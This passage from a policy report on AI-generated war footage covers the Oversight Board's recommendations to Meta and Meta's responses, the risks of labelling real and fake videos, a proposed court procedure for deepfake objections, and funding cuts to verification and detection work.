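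The Board made seven recommendations. Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's co-chair, describes the reply that Meta gave on 8 May 2026:

| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| A separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Quick review of dangerous misinformation without waiting for outside partners | Already part of its work, according to Meta |
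| Provenance records and watermarks on the output of Meta's own AI tools | Partly implemented |
| Provenance records shown to users at scale | Partly implemented |
| Better detection of AI audio, video and images | Partly implemented |
| Much more frequent high-risk labels | Assessing feasibility |
| Clear penalties for failing to disclose AI content | Assessing feasibility |

Mansour notes that Meta has at least partly implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021, but a few have been under assessment for more than two years. He also doubts that Meta's existing process can handle an unforeseen crisis. Local organisations that Meta relies on to flag dangerous content have told the Board that the company now responds to them less. WITNESS had warned on the day of the ruling that Meta had not meaningfully implemented earlier recommendations on AI-generated sexual imagery.

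X also introduced a policy on disclosing AI content during the 2026 war with Iran, according to Space War.

Labels might reduce the number of people a fake deceives, and so reduce the pressure that false footage puts on governments. They would help officials with their own analysts less, and the Board thought the Haifa video unlikely to influence the Israeli government's response directly. Meta's labels don't reduce how widely the platform distributes a post, which led some Board members to call for demotion as well.

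Labels can also mislead users about both fake and real videos. If Meta labels only some fakes, users may assume that an unlabelled clip is real. A false label on a genuine massacre video would let the perpetrators cite Meta when they deny the massacre, and WITNESS reports that Meta has applied AI labels wrongly in a number of cases. Demoting or removing such a video would do even more damage. During a war, Meta should have people check high-risk labels and offer a quick appeal, although both cost far more than automated labels. It should also preserve anything it removes.

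### Deepfake objections in court

The TRUE project found that parties still rarely claim in court that footage is AI-generated, so courts have time to settle a procedure before such claims become common. Yvonne McDermott Rees, one of the project's researchers, points out in the podcast episode *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI* (2026) that manipulated evidence is not a new problem for judges.

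The requirement that an objector give a specific reason for doubt is the second of three steps that Dashti proposes for the ICC:

1. The side that offers a video explains where it came from and how it was preserved, in more detail if the video is central to the case.
2. The side that objects gives its reason, such as conflicting versions of the file or unexplained editing. Saying that deepfakes exist isn't enough, and neither is an unsupported screenshot of a detector score or the absence of a provenance record.
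3. The judges choose a proportionate response. They might order the other side to hand over the original file, hear an expert, give the video less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

The main objection to this procedure is that the accused has a right not to have to disprove the prosecution's case. Dashti replies by comparing the second step to the existing rule that the defence must give notice of an alibi. The comparison works only if the defence can see the original file, because without it they may be unable to say what is wrong with the evidence. When the defence lacks the original, Dashti would therefore require less of them and have judges consider ordering disclosure first.

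International trials usually come years too late to affect an intervention, but foreign ministries could adopt the second step at almost no cost. An official who wanted to set aside a clip would have to record a specific reason and say what evidence would resolve it. Honest doubts would then lead to a request for information. A reluctant official could still find a specific reason, since most war footage has some gap in its history. But colleagues could later check whether anyone had tried to fill that gap.

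### Funding

Most of these proposals depend on skilled people, and several large funders have cut back. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It still pays fact-checkers elsewhere, but during the June 2025 war it had them in Israel but not in Iran.

Government cuts have been much larger. Congress had set aside about $268 million for independent media and the free flow of information abroad in 2025. That March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the administration was cancelling 83% of the programmes of USAID, the US aid agency. The State Department also stopped funding the Yale lab's work to trace Ukrainian children taken to Russia. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. These totals cover far more than verification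 and atrocity prevention, so they don't show how much funding either has lost.

Cuts to detection work also have a delayed effect. WITNESS warns that tools degrade unless developers keep updating and testing them. After receiving noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some of the Force's teams had to update their models to handle background sound. An unmaintained detector will still produce a score, and an official in a hurry may not know when the detector was last updated.
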